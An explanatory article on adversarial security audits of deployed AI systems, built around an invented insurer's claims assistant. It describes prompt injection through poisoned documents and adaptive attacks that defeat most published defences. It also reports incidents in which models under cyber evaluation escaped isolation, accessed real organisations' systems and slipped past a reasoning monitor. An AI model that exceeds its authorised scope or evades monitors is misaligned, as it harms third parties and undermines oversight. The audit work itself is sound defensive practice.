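# Adversarial security audits of deployed AI models, and how they detect control drift

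## What is audited, and what counts as a control

An adversarial security audit of an AI system is an authorised examination in which testers attack a system already in use to find out whether its security and privacy safeguards do what its operator claims. These systems run on language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write answers to the text they receive. Insurers, hospitals and public offices connect such models to their own records and rely on safeguards that govern who may see which data, how long the data is stored and whether a reader could recognise a person in it. Testers judge their findings against criteria they agreed with the operator beforehand. They repeat the audit because a safeguard can weaken after launch without anyone having decided to weaken it, which is called control drift.

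### The parts of a deployed system

An employee at work uses a deployed system, which consists of a language model and its standing instructions, data sources, tools, filters, accounts and logs. The model by itself has no customer files or list of users.

When someone asks a question, these parts operate roughly in sequence. The employee signs in, and the account determines what that person may see. The application puts the question into the model's input along with standing instructions, called the system prompt. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, describes the system prompt as predefined input that guides the model's behaviour and often sets its tone and rules. In a step called retrieval, the application also searches the organisation's documents and copies passages that look relevant into the same input, so that the model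 can answer from them. The model's output may contain a request to use a tool, for example to look up a payment or send an email, and ordinary software then carries out the request. Filters, one form of what ETSI calls guardrails, block or limit text on its way in or out. Logs record the prompts, the answers and often the steps between.

Several companies are usually involved in a deployed AI system. The model provider trains the model, the application builder turns it into a product, and the organisation using it supplies the data and staff. A cloud platform often hosts the system. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sets out who is responsible for what in a series of tables, and the simplified division below largely follows it.

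| Part | What it does | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes the answer | The model provider trains and tests it; the builder or the organisation chooses it |
| Standing instructions | Fix the task, the tone and the rules | The application builder |
| Retrieval | Brings documents into the model's input | The builder makes the connection; the organisation classifies the documents and decides which ones the system may reach |
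| Tools | Look things up or act in other software | The builder sets the access limits; the organisation sets the business rules |
| Filters | Block or limit text going in or out | The model provider and the platform supply general ones; the builder adds its own |
| Accounts | Identify users and carry their permissions | The platform supplies the sign-in machinery; the organisation decides who gets which rights |
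| Logs | Record prompts, answers and actions | The platform supplies the storage settings; the organisation decides how long to keep what |

The division of responsibility depends on how an organisation buys the system. In CoSAI's scheme, a customer who buys a finished product such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot is responsible for its configuration, the business rules and the classification of the customer's data, while the vendor handles the application's design and safety systems. A customer who builds on a managed platform such as AWS Bedrock is also responsible for the design, the safety systems and the security of the connections. A customer who rents servers is responsible for nearly everything. One company can also have several roles. ETSI treats a business that creates a model and uses it in-house as both developer and system operator, and it defines a separate role, the data custodian,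 for whoever controls the permissions on the data. Developers should check that the custodian's requirements were implemented in the system.

CoSAI gives an example of why the division of responsibility matters to an auditor. An attacker uses prompt injection (text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction) to make a customer chatbot reveal personal details from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it. The platform is responsible for the isolation that should have limited the damage. The builder is responsible for input checks and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from those details, and the organisation for classifying the data and defining what the chatbot could access. CoSAI expects that, without this division, the provider would blame the configuration, the platform would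 blame its customer and the builder would blame the limits of the model.

The framework's principle is that each component has exactly one accountable party, but its tables do not follow this consistently. The application builder's duties include managing user access, while the table for identity and access management makes the organisation accountable and gives the builder a supporting role. Microsoft's account of shared responsibility leaves identity and access with the customer. An auditor therefore has to read the contracts and check who actually holds the administrator rights before deciding who is accountable for a failure.

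### An invented example: the insurer's claims assistant

The example used from here on is an invented insurer, and any figures about it are illustrative. The insurer runs a claims assistant that a software firm built for it, using another company's model on a cloud platform. Claims handlers ask the assistant about their files, for example what a garage quoted for a repair or whether a doctor's report has arrived. Analysts at the insurer later read the logs to learn what staff ask and where the answers fall short.

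The insurer promises that the assistant shows staff only the files that match their clearance, deletes prompts after 30 days, and strips identities from the logs before the analysts see them.

### Controls as testable statements

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *security control* as any safeguard or countermeasure that an organisation prescribes to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. A locked server room, a staff training course and a line of code can all be controls. SC Media, a trade publication, distinguishes preventive controls, which constrain what a system can do, from detective controls, which observe what it has done. An alarm that goes off when one handler queries hundreds of files in an hour would be a detective control, and a tester would check it by setting it off.

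For an audit, the definition must also require that somebody be able to show that the control failed. "We keep customer data secure" does not meet this condition, because almost no observation would contradict it. "The assistant deletes prompts after 30 days" comes much closer but is still ambiguous. The 30 days might start when the handler sends the prompt or when the conversation closes. "Prompts" might or might not include the passages that retrieval added from claim files, and the backups may keep copies of both. An auditor could work with "No copy of a prompt, including any file passages added to it, remains in any store 30 days after the handler sent it," because finding a single copy on day 31 would refute it.

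The insurer's other promises need the same treatment. The promise about access should cover the content of forbidden files as well as the files themselves, because a summary also discloses that content. The promise about identities is the vaguest, and the insurer has to say whether the logs will be pseudonymised or anonymised. If the software removes names but leaves policy numbers, the logs are pseudonymised, because the insurer can still match each entry to a customer. Logs are anonymised only if nobody could identify a person from them by means reasonably likely to be used. The insurer also has to say what belongs to a log. CoSAI points out that the working state of an AI agent (a system that carries out several steps by itself), including its intermediate reasoning and its history of tool calls, may count as a record under data regulations.

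NIST's guide to assessing controls, Special Publication 800-53A, breaks each control down in a similar way. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, a set of online notes on the guide, calls these parts determination statements. The assessor marks each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". "Other than satisfied" means there is a potential anomaly in the part of the control that the statement covers, and the organisation decides afterwards how much risk the anomaly carries. Several controls may protect the same thing, so one can fail without exposing any data. NIST warned that assessments "are not about checklists" when it announced the draft of the current revision in *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls*.

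Auditors distinguish a control's design, which is whether it would achieve its purpose if followed, from its operating effectiveness, which is whether it worked in practice over a period. Suppose the insurer's deletion program runs every night and clears the main prompt store on time, but the software firm keeps a second copy for debugging that the program never touches. The control is badly designed even though every run succeeds. If the program instead covered every copy but stopped for six weeks because a password expired, the design would be sound but the control would not have operated effectively.

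The assessment step of NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) covers both faults, since it determines whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". NIST's *control effectiveness* entry covers only the last of these, whether the control contributes to reducing risk. By that measure, a deletion program that always runs as designed can still do little to reduce risk if it misses the copy a thief would find. Design and operation also require different evidence. An auditor can often find a design fault from a diagram in an afternoon, but a claim about six months of operation needs records from those months or tests spread across them.

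### Examine, interview and test

NIST's *assessment method* entry lists three ways for assessors to get evidence: examine, interview and test. Its *examine* entry defines examining as checking, inspecting, reviewing, observing, studying or analysing something to understand it or obtain evidence. For an AI system, assessors mostly examine documents, settings and logs. They interview the people who run the system. In a test, they exercise a mechanism or an activity under specified conditions and compare the actual behaviour with the expected behaviour.

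To audit the insurer's access control, the auditor might first compare the list of staff clearances with the permissions on the document store, then read the assistant's system prompt. This review alone can reveal a serious weakness. For example, the document store may give the assistant every file, so that motor claims staff are kept out of injury files only by an instruction in the system prompt not to discuss them. An interview can reveal undocumented practices. An administrator may say that she updates permissions by hand on Fridays, which means a handler who changes teams can keep the old access rights for up to a week. To test the control, the auditor signs in with a motor handler's account and tries to get at the contents of an injury file.

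Each method makes up for weaknesses in the others. A policy records what its writer intended, staff tend to describe a normal week, and a test covers only the attempts the tester made. But *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* does not require every method for every item. Under its approach, the quality of the result depends on the reasons for choosing a method, and assessors can set both the depth (how rigorous the work is) and the coverage (how many items, and of which types) to basic, focused or comprehensive. Comprehensive testing assumes substantial knowledge of the system's inner workings, including design documents and source code, which an insurer may be unable to supply for a model it rents.

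The same notes cover controls that a system inherits. If the cloud platform encrypts all its storage, the insurer's assessor does not reassess the encryption, but does verify that the claims assistant uses it. With so many suppliers in one system, a control can easily be missing because someone assumed it was in use and did not check.

### How an adversarial audit differs from its neighbours

People use "audit", "penetration test" and "red teaming" loosely, and the activities overlap. Red teaming began in the early 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US military in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. People in computer security later adopted "red team" to mean a group that attacks an organisation at its request.

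One fault in the insurer's assistant is enough to distinguish the activities. A handler cleared for motor claims asks it to compare two settlements, and the answer includes a diagnosis from an injury file.

A penetration tester would use the diagnosis as a way in, document the route, see how much further it leads and report how much effort it took. NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes assessors who try to circumvent or defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* suggests viewing such a test as a way to uncover weaknesses rather than to verify security features, yet it also lists validating existing controls among the things an effective penetration test does. Penetration tests and audits therefore differ more in purpose than in technique, and an audit may well include a penetration test.

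A red-team exercise has a wider target. NIST's *red team exercise* entry defines it as a simulated attempt by an adversary to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, under conditions that reflect the real world. The team might steal a handler's password, use the assistant to collect diagnoses and then watch whether anyone at the insurer notices. The faulty answer is one step in a longer attack, which tests the insurer's staff as much as its software. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry defines a narrower activity, a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with its developers. A report that mentions "red teaming" may refer to either.

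A model benchmark would probably miss the fault. It scores models on a fixed set of tasks so that people can compare them. Even a benchmark on resistance to prompt injection normally runs without the insurer's files, accounts or permissions, and the diagnosis leaked through them. A high score is evidence about the model, which is only one part of the deployed system.

A certification body checks an organisation or a service against a published standard. It might check whether the insurer has an access policy, a person responsible for it and a record of regular reviews, and it might sample some of those reviews. Depending on what the certificate covers, the insurer could pass all these checks while the assistant kept giving diagnoses.

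The adversarial audit starts from the control, which is that the assistant gives no handler any content from a file outside that handler's clearance. The auditor tries to break this control from several kinds of account and by several routes, examines the permissions and logs, and records whether it held. ETSI recommends that security testing be done by independent security testers with skills relevant to the AI system. In this case the control failed, and the cause still has to be found. If the retrieval search ignored clearances, the software firm needs to fix it. If the insurer had given the handler the wrong rights, the assistant worked as built and the fault lies in the accounts.

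## How an adversarial audit is carried out

Breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime in many countries, so an audit of the insurer's assistant begins with written permission. The insurer cannot grant all of it alone, because the terms of the software firm, the cloud platform or the model provider may forbid attacks or require notice. The auditor needs written consent for every part of the system that the tests will touch.

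### Authorisation and scope

A commentary in SC Media lists what security teams already write into a penetration test contract: the targets, the excluded systems, the credentials, the conditions for stopping, a duty to report any contact with production data, and rules for keeping and destroying evidence. A contract to audit an AI system needs the same terms and also needs to name the system's components. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) tells auditors to check that the scope explicitly includes the AI functions. If the scope mentions only "the claims application", the parties may later dispute whether it included the search index or the log store.

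Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, distinguish red teaming a model from red teaming the whole system around it. They argue that current practice focuses on the model and neglects how it interacts with users and its surroundings. For the insurer, an audit of the model alone would leave all three promises largely untested.

The document also defines failure for each control, including whether a paraphrase of an injury file counts. The parties should settle this before testing, because afterwards the insurer has a motive to call a paraphrase harmless.

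### Attacker profiles

An attacker profile describes who the auditor pretends to be, what access that person starts with and what they want. A control can stop one kind of attacker but not another, so the audit report needs to state which profile was used for each result.

As an outsider with no account, the auditor tests whether a stranger can reach the assistant or its stored logs. As an ordinary user with a valid account, the auditor asks for more than the account allows, like the motor handler who asks about an injury file, perhaps out of curiosity.

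Insiders have wider access rights than handlers. An engineer at the software firm may be able to read the debugging copies of prompts, and an analyst could work out who a customer is by comparing the stripped logs with the claims database. Insiders therefore matter more than handlers when testing the promises about deletion and identity.

An attacker can also reach the model through a poisoned document, without signing in. The attacker sends the insurer an ordinary-looking garage quote that contains instructions for the model, and an unsuspecting handler opens it. If the model follows them, the attacker is acting with the handler's permissions. The auditor has to play both the attacker and the handler.

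Majumdar and colleagues write that most AI experts overlook insider risks and that most testing is limited to English. They also recommend focusing on realistic attacks, which are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. A good starting point for an auditor with little time is to make plain requests from a handler's account, in every language the handlers use.

### How much the auditor may see

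*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by what the auditor can access. Black-box, grey-box and white-box describe levels of access to the AI system's inner workings, while "outside-the-box" access covers information about how people built and deployed it. Security testers often use "grey-box" more loosely, for any partial knowledge, such as a user account and a diagram of the system. The table applies the paper's stricter definitions to a deployed system like the insurer's.

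| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | That a forbidden result occurs with a given account and input | Which part failed |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of the words the model might write next | How close the model came to a forbidden answer, which helps to steer attacks | Most of the model's inner workings |
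| White-box | The model's full internals and the ability to train it further | Weaknesses that automated search finds, and abilities hidden by safety training | How the organisation set up the rest of the system |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, data, deployment details, results of internal tests | Which setting or decision probably allowed a failure | Whether the running system matches the documents |

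Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter and tend to miss unusual failures. They also cannot examine the system's parts separately. Suppose the assistant refuses a motor handler's question about an injury. The document store may have withheld the file, or it may have released the file and an output filter caught the word "diagnosis". The tester sees the same refusal either way, but in the second case a handler might get past the filter by avoiding the word. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

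An auditor with white-box access can calculate how small changes to an input would change the output, and use software to search for inputs that defeat a safeguard. These searches can produce strings of apparent nonsense that a human tester would be unlikely to try. The auditor can also train the model further on a few examples. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed almost all of a model's safety measures this way, which suggests that the measures had only hidden the model's harmful abilities.

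*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit. Black-box testing produces evidence from the audited system itself and shows how that system would behave in practice. It works on any model, is easy to repeat and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper doesn't settle when an auditor needs deeper access, so it is compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues say.

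The main risk of giving auditors deeper access is a leak. If a model's weights (the numbers produced by training) got out, the developer could lose trade secrets and other people could misuse the model. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They also suggest having auditors work in secure rooms at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site, and binding them to confidentiality as financial auditors are. They acknowledge that on-site work is costly and that designing an interface both flexible and secure enough is an unsolved problem.

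Attackers can also target auditors. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its infrastructure in May, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Some developers have still given auditors more access. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has opened internal systems to METR's researchers for safety reviews. METR wants outside experts who investigate serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

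The insurer could not offer white-box access to a model it rents. Its auditor also has less need of it, because the clearance list, the retrieval code and the storage settings will explain most failures of the insurer's three promises. White-box access would matter more if a promise depended on the model following instructions, for example if only an instruction kept motor handlers out of injury files.

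### Production or a copy

Testing the production system that claims handlers use every day gives the most direct evidence, but it also carries the most risk, because a successful attack may put a real customer's diagnosis in the auditor's notes or send a real email. Testing a copy with invented claim files avoids this. However, the copy may have an older search index, simpler permissions or a disabled filter, so a pass there is weak evidence that production would also pass.

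Auditors can run any test that might change or disclose real data on a copy of the production system, then confirm the important findings in production using test accounts and invented files. They list the known differences between the two systems and state which one each test ran on.

The parties also agree in advance when testing must stop. The insurer might require a stop if a real customer's data appears, an action falls outside the agreed scope, or handlers notice a slowdown. Each side names someone who can halt the tests at any hour and knows whom to call next.

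### When an isolated environment is connected

Isolating a copy is also a control, and it can fail. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies learned that isolation had failed in tests of how well their models could break into computers. The tests used fictional company networks, but some of the models reached real organisations. Unlike the insurer's assistant, these models were playing the attacker, but their testers relied on the same kind of separation from the outside world.

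Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in environments run by Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for AI developers. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew about it. One exercise also used an invented company name that matched a real website's address. In six runs, the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The two that Anthropic had contacted by then had not noticed the access.

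After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from an isolated test environment, Anthropic began a review on 23 July to look for such cases and halted all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found the three cases among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began notifying the affected organisations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reports a fourth case, from January, that the first review missed. That review covered runs that the company believed could have reached the internet, but its automated search missed a set that also could. Staff found that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million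 it flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity. METR's separate investigation matters because a Claude model did much of the checking. Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it.

Anthropic also changed its explanation in the second review. In July it had said the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, but it would have missed one of the incidents because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. An auditor should therefore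 include a model's stated reasons in the record without assuming that they explain its actions.

OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had also attacked a real website during an Irregular exercise that both sides believed was offline. It described a different kind of failure at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. Its instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how the models could use the internet. Some models took unauthorised actions on outside services. AISI detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. Anthropic's cases had gone unnoticed for months, and Anthropic has said that it generally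 checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that such cases are hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because the logs of a hacking exercise are full of activity that ordinary monitoring tools flag as suspicious. Irregular says that its customers' disclosures all concern one underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which each of its first three cases involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record, a news site, that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

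Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed its logs and now wants to recheck every evaluation before each run, since someone may register a real website under a fictional name at any time. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees scope, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. The most detailed changes are in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Anthropic asks its partners to verify isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, before the real test starts. Partners should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target may look for another way. They should tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it that it has no access, which may be wrong. A monitor that has been given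 the scope should alert a human and end any run that goes outside it.

These measures address different failures. A check of the network settings would probably have caught the problem at Irregular, but it would not have caught the escape that OpenAI disclosed in July, when models exploited a previously unknown flaw. SC Media's commentary warns against conflating the two incidents.

The insurer's auditor can do much of this before the first attack. From inside the copy, the auditor tries to reach an outside address and confirms that the attempt fails, then checks that the email tool delivers only to a test mailbox. The auditor also searches for the names of the invented claimants and garages to see whether any belongs to a real person or business.

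### Attack runs and the evidence record

The auditor then tests the controls one profile at a time. With the motor handler's account, this might mean asking for an injury file directly, asking for a summary of it, and asking a question the assistant can answer only from the file. Where possible, the auditor changes one thing at a time so that the cause of any difference in the result can be identified. The auditor also repeats each attempt, because a model can answer the same question differently.

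A finding is of little use if nobody can repeat the test that produced it. SC Media's commentary proposes a dated record of every run, comparable to the records that software teams keep when they change a live system. For the insurer's assistant, the record should contain:

- the exact identifier of the model, since a provider may update the model behind a familiar product name;
- the full text of the standing instructions;
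- the settings, including any that control randomness, and which filters were on;
- the permissions of the test account and of the assistant at that moment;
- the date and time;
- the exact inputs, including uploaded documents and the passages that retrieval added;
- the complete outputs, including requests to tools and what the tools returned;
- the version of the test environment, the network access it really had and the list of permitted targets.

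If the assistant discloses a diagnosis, the retrieved passages may show that the document store released an injury file. Without them, the auditor knows only that the diagnosis appeared. For systems that take actions as well as answer questions, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from the source data through retrieval and decision to the action and its effect. If the assistant emailed the diagnosis to a garage, this chain would connect the email to the passage that supplied the diagnosis.

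The record creates its own privacy problem because it may contain the leaked diagnosis and certainly contains prompts, which the insurer has promised to delete after 30 days. The contract must therefore specify who may read the evidence, how long the auditor may keep it and whether it is exempt from the deletion promise. Testing with invented claim files reduces the problem considerably.

The contract should also cover faults discovered later. SC Media's commentary recommends that a testing firm notify every customer whose runs used a defective environment, even if the firm found the defect during another customer's test. Customers should also have the right to ask which of their past runs the defect affected. A firm that did not record its configurations at the time may be unable to answer.

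### Severity, repair and retest

For each failure, the auditor rates how much harm it could do and how easily an attacker could cause it. The leaked diagnosis would rate high, because health data is sensitive and any motor handler could obtain it with an ordinary question. The same leak would rate lower if it required an administrator's password and set off an alarm. The audit report should give these reasons beside the rating, so that the insurer can accept the facts but still dispute the judgement.

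Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, each finding should have a documented repair plan with an owner, a status, timestamps and evidence of completion. Auditors should also confirm that the organisation dealt with problems according to their criticality and verified the fixes after deployment. Majumdar and colleagues add that someone must check whether a fix has introduced new problems. They argue that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" without this follow-up.

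Suppose the software firm responds to the leak with a filter that blocks the word "diagnosis". The auditor repeats the original test with the same account, settings and inputs, and the assistant passes. The auditor then asks what the doctor found, and the assistant describes the injury. The filter blocks one wording of the attack, but the system still retrieves files without checking the handler's clearance. The finding stays open until the firm adds that check before retrieval.

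The auditor retests the repaired assistant with the original attack and new variants of it, then with normal work, because motor claims handlers who are refused their own files may start sharing passwords or copying documents into other tools. Once the repair is live, the auditor repeats the key tests in production, since the software firm may have fixed only the test copy. Repeated testing is needed to check whether the repair still works months later.

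### Testing without a contract

Some people find faults in systems that nobody asked them to test. If the insurer opened a version of the assistant to its customers, one of them might see part of a stranger's claim in an answer and want to know how far the problem went. That customer has no contract to test the system, and probing further could break the law even with good intentions. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, much depends on whether the access was authorised. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

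A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to take such steps against people who test in good faith and follow its published rules. The rules might require researchers to use their own accounts, stop as soon as they see someone else's data and report the fault privately before publishing it. The promise binds only the company that makes it, so a safe harbour from the insurer would not stop the cloud platform or the model provider from objecting.

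Researchers' legal position depends on what testing a developer's policy permits and what protection it promises. Anthropic, for instance, has a public Responsible Disclosure Policy with a form for reporting security vulnerabilities, but a reporting form alone does not give researchers a safe harbour. A researcher who finds neither permission to test nor a promise of protection should report what they have already seen and get written authorisation before going further.

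## What a simulated attack proves

Suppose the insurer's auditor attacks the claims assistant for two weeks from a motor handler's account and never gets anything out of an injury file. The insurer would like to conclude that its access control works. That conclusion rests on three premises:

- The auditor's attacks resemble the ones a real attacker would make.
- The auditor would have noticed a forbidden disclosure.
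- The auditor attacked the same system that the handlers use.

A failed attack is evidence that the assistant is safe if the attacks were strong, the auditor would have noticed a leak, and the tested copy had no better protection than the original. The harder the auditor tried to break in, the stronger the evidence. If any of these conditions is false, the assistant may have looked safe only because the test was flawed.

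### One success against many failures

A successful attack is easier to interpret. The insurer's promise about access covers every request, so one disclosed diagnosis breaks it, however odd the request. The auditor only has to rule out a false alarm, for example by checking the file to make sure the model did not make up the diagnosis. The auditor may rate the fault as less severe if few people would think of the attack.

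Failed attacks cannot prove that an assistant will never produce a forbidden result, because the next request might work. They can only put an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail. Auditors express this with the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve a defined forbidden result. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn that the rate comes from one test session and may differ in another. They suggest repeating the whole test to get an approximate value.

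People also use the same name for rates that count different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published rates count the attacker's goals, not the attempts. Suppose an auditor tries ten times to extract information from each of 30 injury files, and succeeds once with each of five files. The rate is 5 in 300 (1.7%) by attempt and 5 in 30 (17%) by file. Both figures are correct, but a reader who doesn't know which one the auditor used could be wrong by a factor of ten.

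### What 300 failed attempts show

Suppose the auditor makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. At *p* = 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one such audit in 20 would find nothing. The auditor can therefore give about 1% as a 95% upper bound on the rate, though the true rate could be zero. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this bound.

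A 1% success rate matters because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At 1% per attempt, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An audit with 300 failed attempts therefore cannot rule out that a persistent handler would probably get a diagnosis within 100 requests.

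| Independent attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the rate | Attacker's chance in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | over 99% |
| 300 | about 1% | about 63% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 10% |

Chouldechova and colleagues show how much repetition alone can raise an attack's success rate. In one published comparison, an attack method had a success rate of 89% and a rival only 31%. The first method was credited with achieving a goal if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the rival was allowed only one response per goal. Even with a 1% chance per response, 392 responses would produce at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2, 50 times each at a setting that makes answers very random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In another study, the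 best of 17 specialised attack methods had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repeating plain requests seems to have worked nearly as well as the best specialised method.

### When attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. The assumption fails if the auditor repeats the same request to a model whose settings make it answer the same way each time, since 300 such attempts provide no more evidence than one. It also fails for close variants. If the auditor uses 30 wordings ten times each, and success depends only on the wording, the test contains 30 independent attempts and the upper bound is about 10%. An auditor should therefore report the number of different attacks as well as the total number of attempts.

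An average rate can also hide large differences between attacks. If 1% of attempts succeed, every wording might have a 1% chance, or one wording in a hundred might always work and the rest never. In the second case, an attacker who learns the working wording from someone else succeeds on the first attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder form of this in Llama 2. Making the answers more random left the average success rate of a single attempt at around 20% across most settings. But it gave more requests at least a small chance of success, so the share that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose.

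Real attackers make the assumption less realistic still, because they learn from each failure.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The upper bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. A tester prepares these attacks in advance and sends them unchanged, so the bound doesn't cover an adaptive attacker, who studies how the defence responds, changes the attack and tries again.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how much the results can differ. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere examined 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own safety rules). Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing with a fixed collection of known attacks or a general-purpose search program with little computing power.

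Nasr and colleagues chose the attack most likely to work against each defence. Their three automated methods improved prompts over many rounds. One used the model's internal calculations, another trained a separate language model to write attacks, and the third altered prompts and kept the best. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences change the prompt to emphasise the user's real task. Against these, the attack success rate was as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks got past three of four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. Another defence runs the model twice and compares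 its actions. It failed against 76% of attacks designed without knowledge of how it worked and 95% of those designed with that knowledge, so keeping the method secret helped only a little.

The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of tests, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. An auditor who uses only software may therefore miss attacks that people would find.

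These rates do not predict how often a motor handler would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests they gave the attack program the filter's confidence scores. They tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. The tests also differed between defences, so the rates cannot be used to rank them. But the results do show that a near-zero success rate for old, fixed attacks is very weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker. In their view, even a test that tries as hard as possible can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

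### What the public competitions found

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with a larger group of human attackers from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by AISI and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated work settings for a share of $171,800. The models had rules to follow and simulated tools, and one of the attackers' tasks was to obtain another patient's medical records.

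Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The organisers report an overall rate of 12.7% because they divided successes by user sessions instead of attempts. Every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for indirect attacks hidden in material the model read. For breaches of confidentiality, the figures were 7.8% and 29.8%. If the insurer's assistant is similar, the auditor should spend more time on attacks hidden in garage quotes than on a handler's direct questions.

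The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten, most models came close to 100%. A fixed collection like this can be a demanding test if it is recent and the defenders have not prepared for it. But each attack had already worked on some model, so the result applies to an attacker with a good collection, not to a beginner.

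The count of successes may be somewhat high. Automated graders judged the attempts first, and human experts reviewed a case only after an appeal. Participants had good reason to appeal when a grader missed a success but little reason to report a success it had awarded by mistake.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up competition limited to indirect attacks. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the answer the user saw. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

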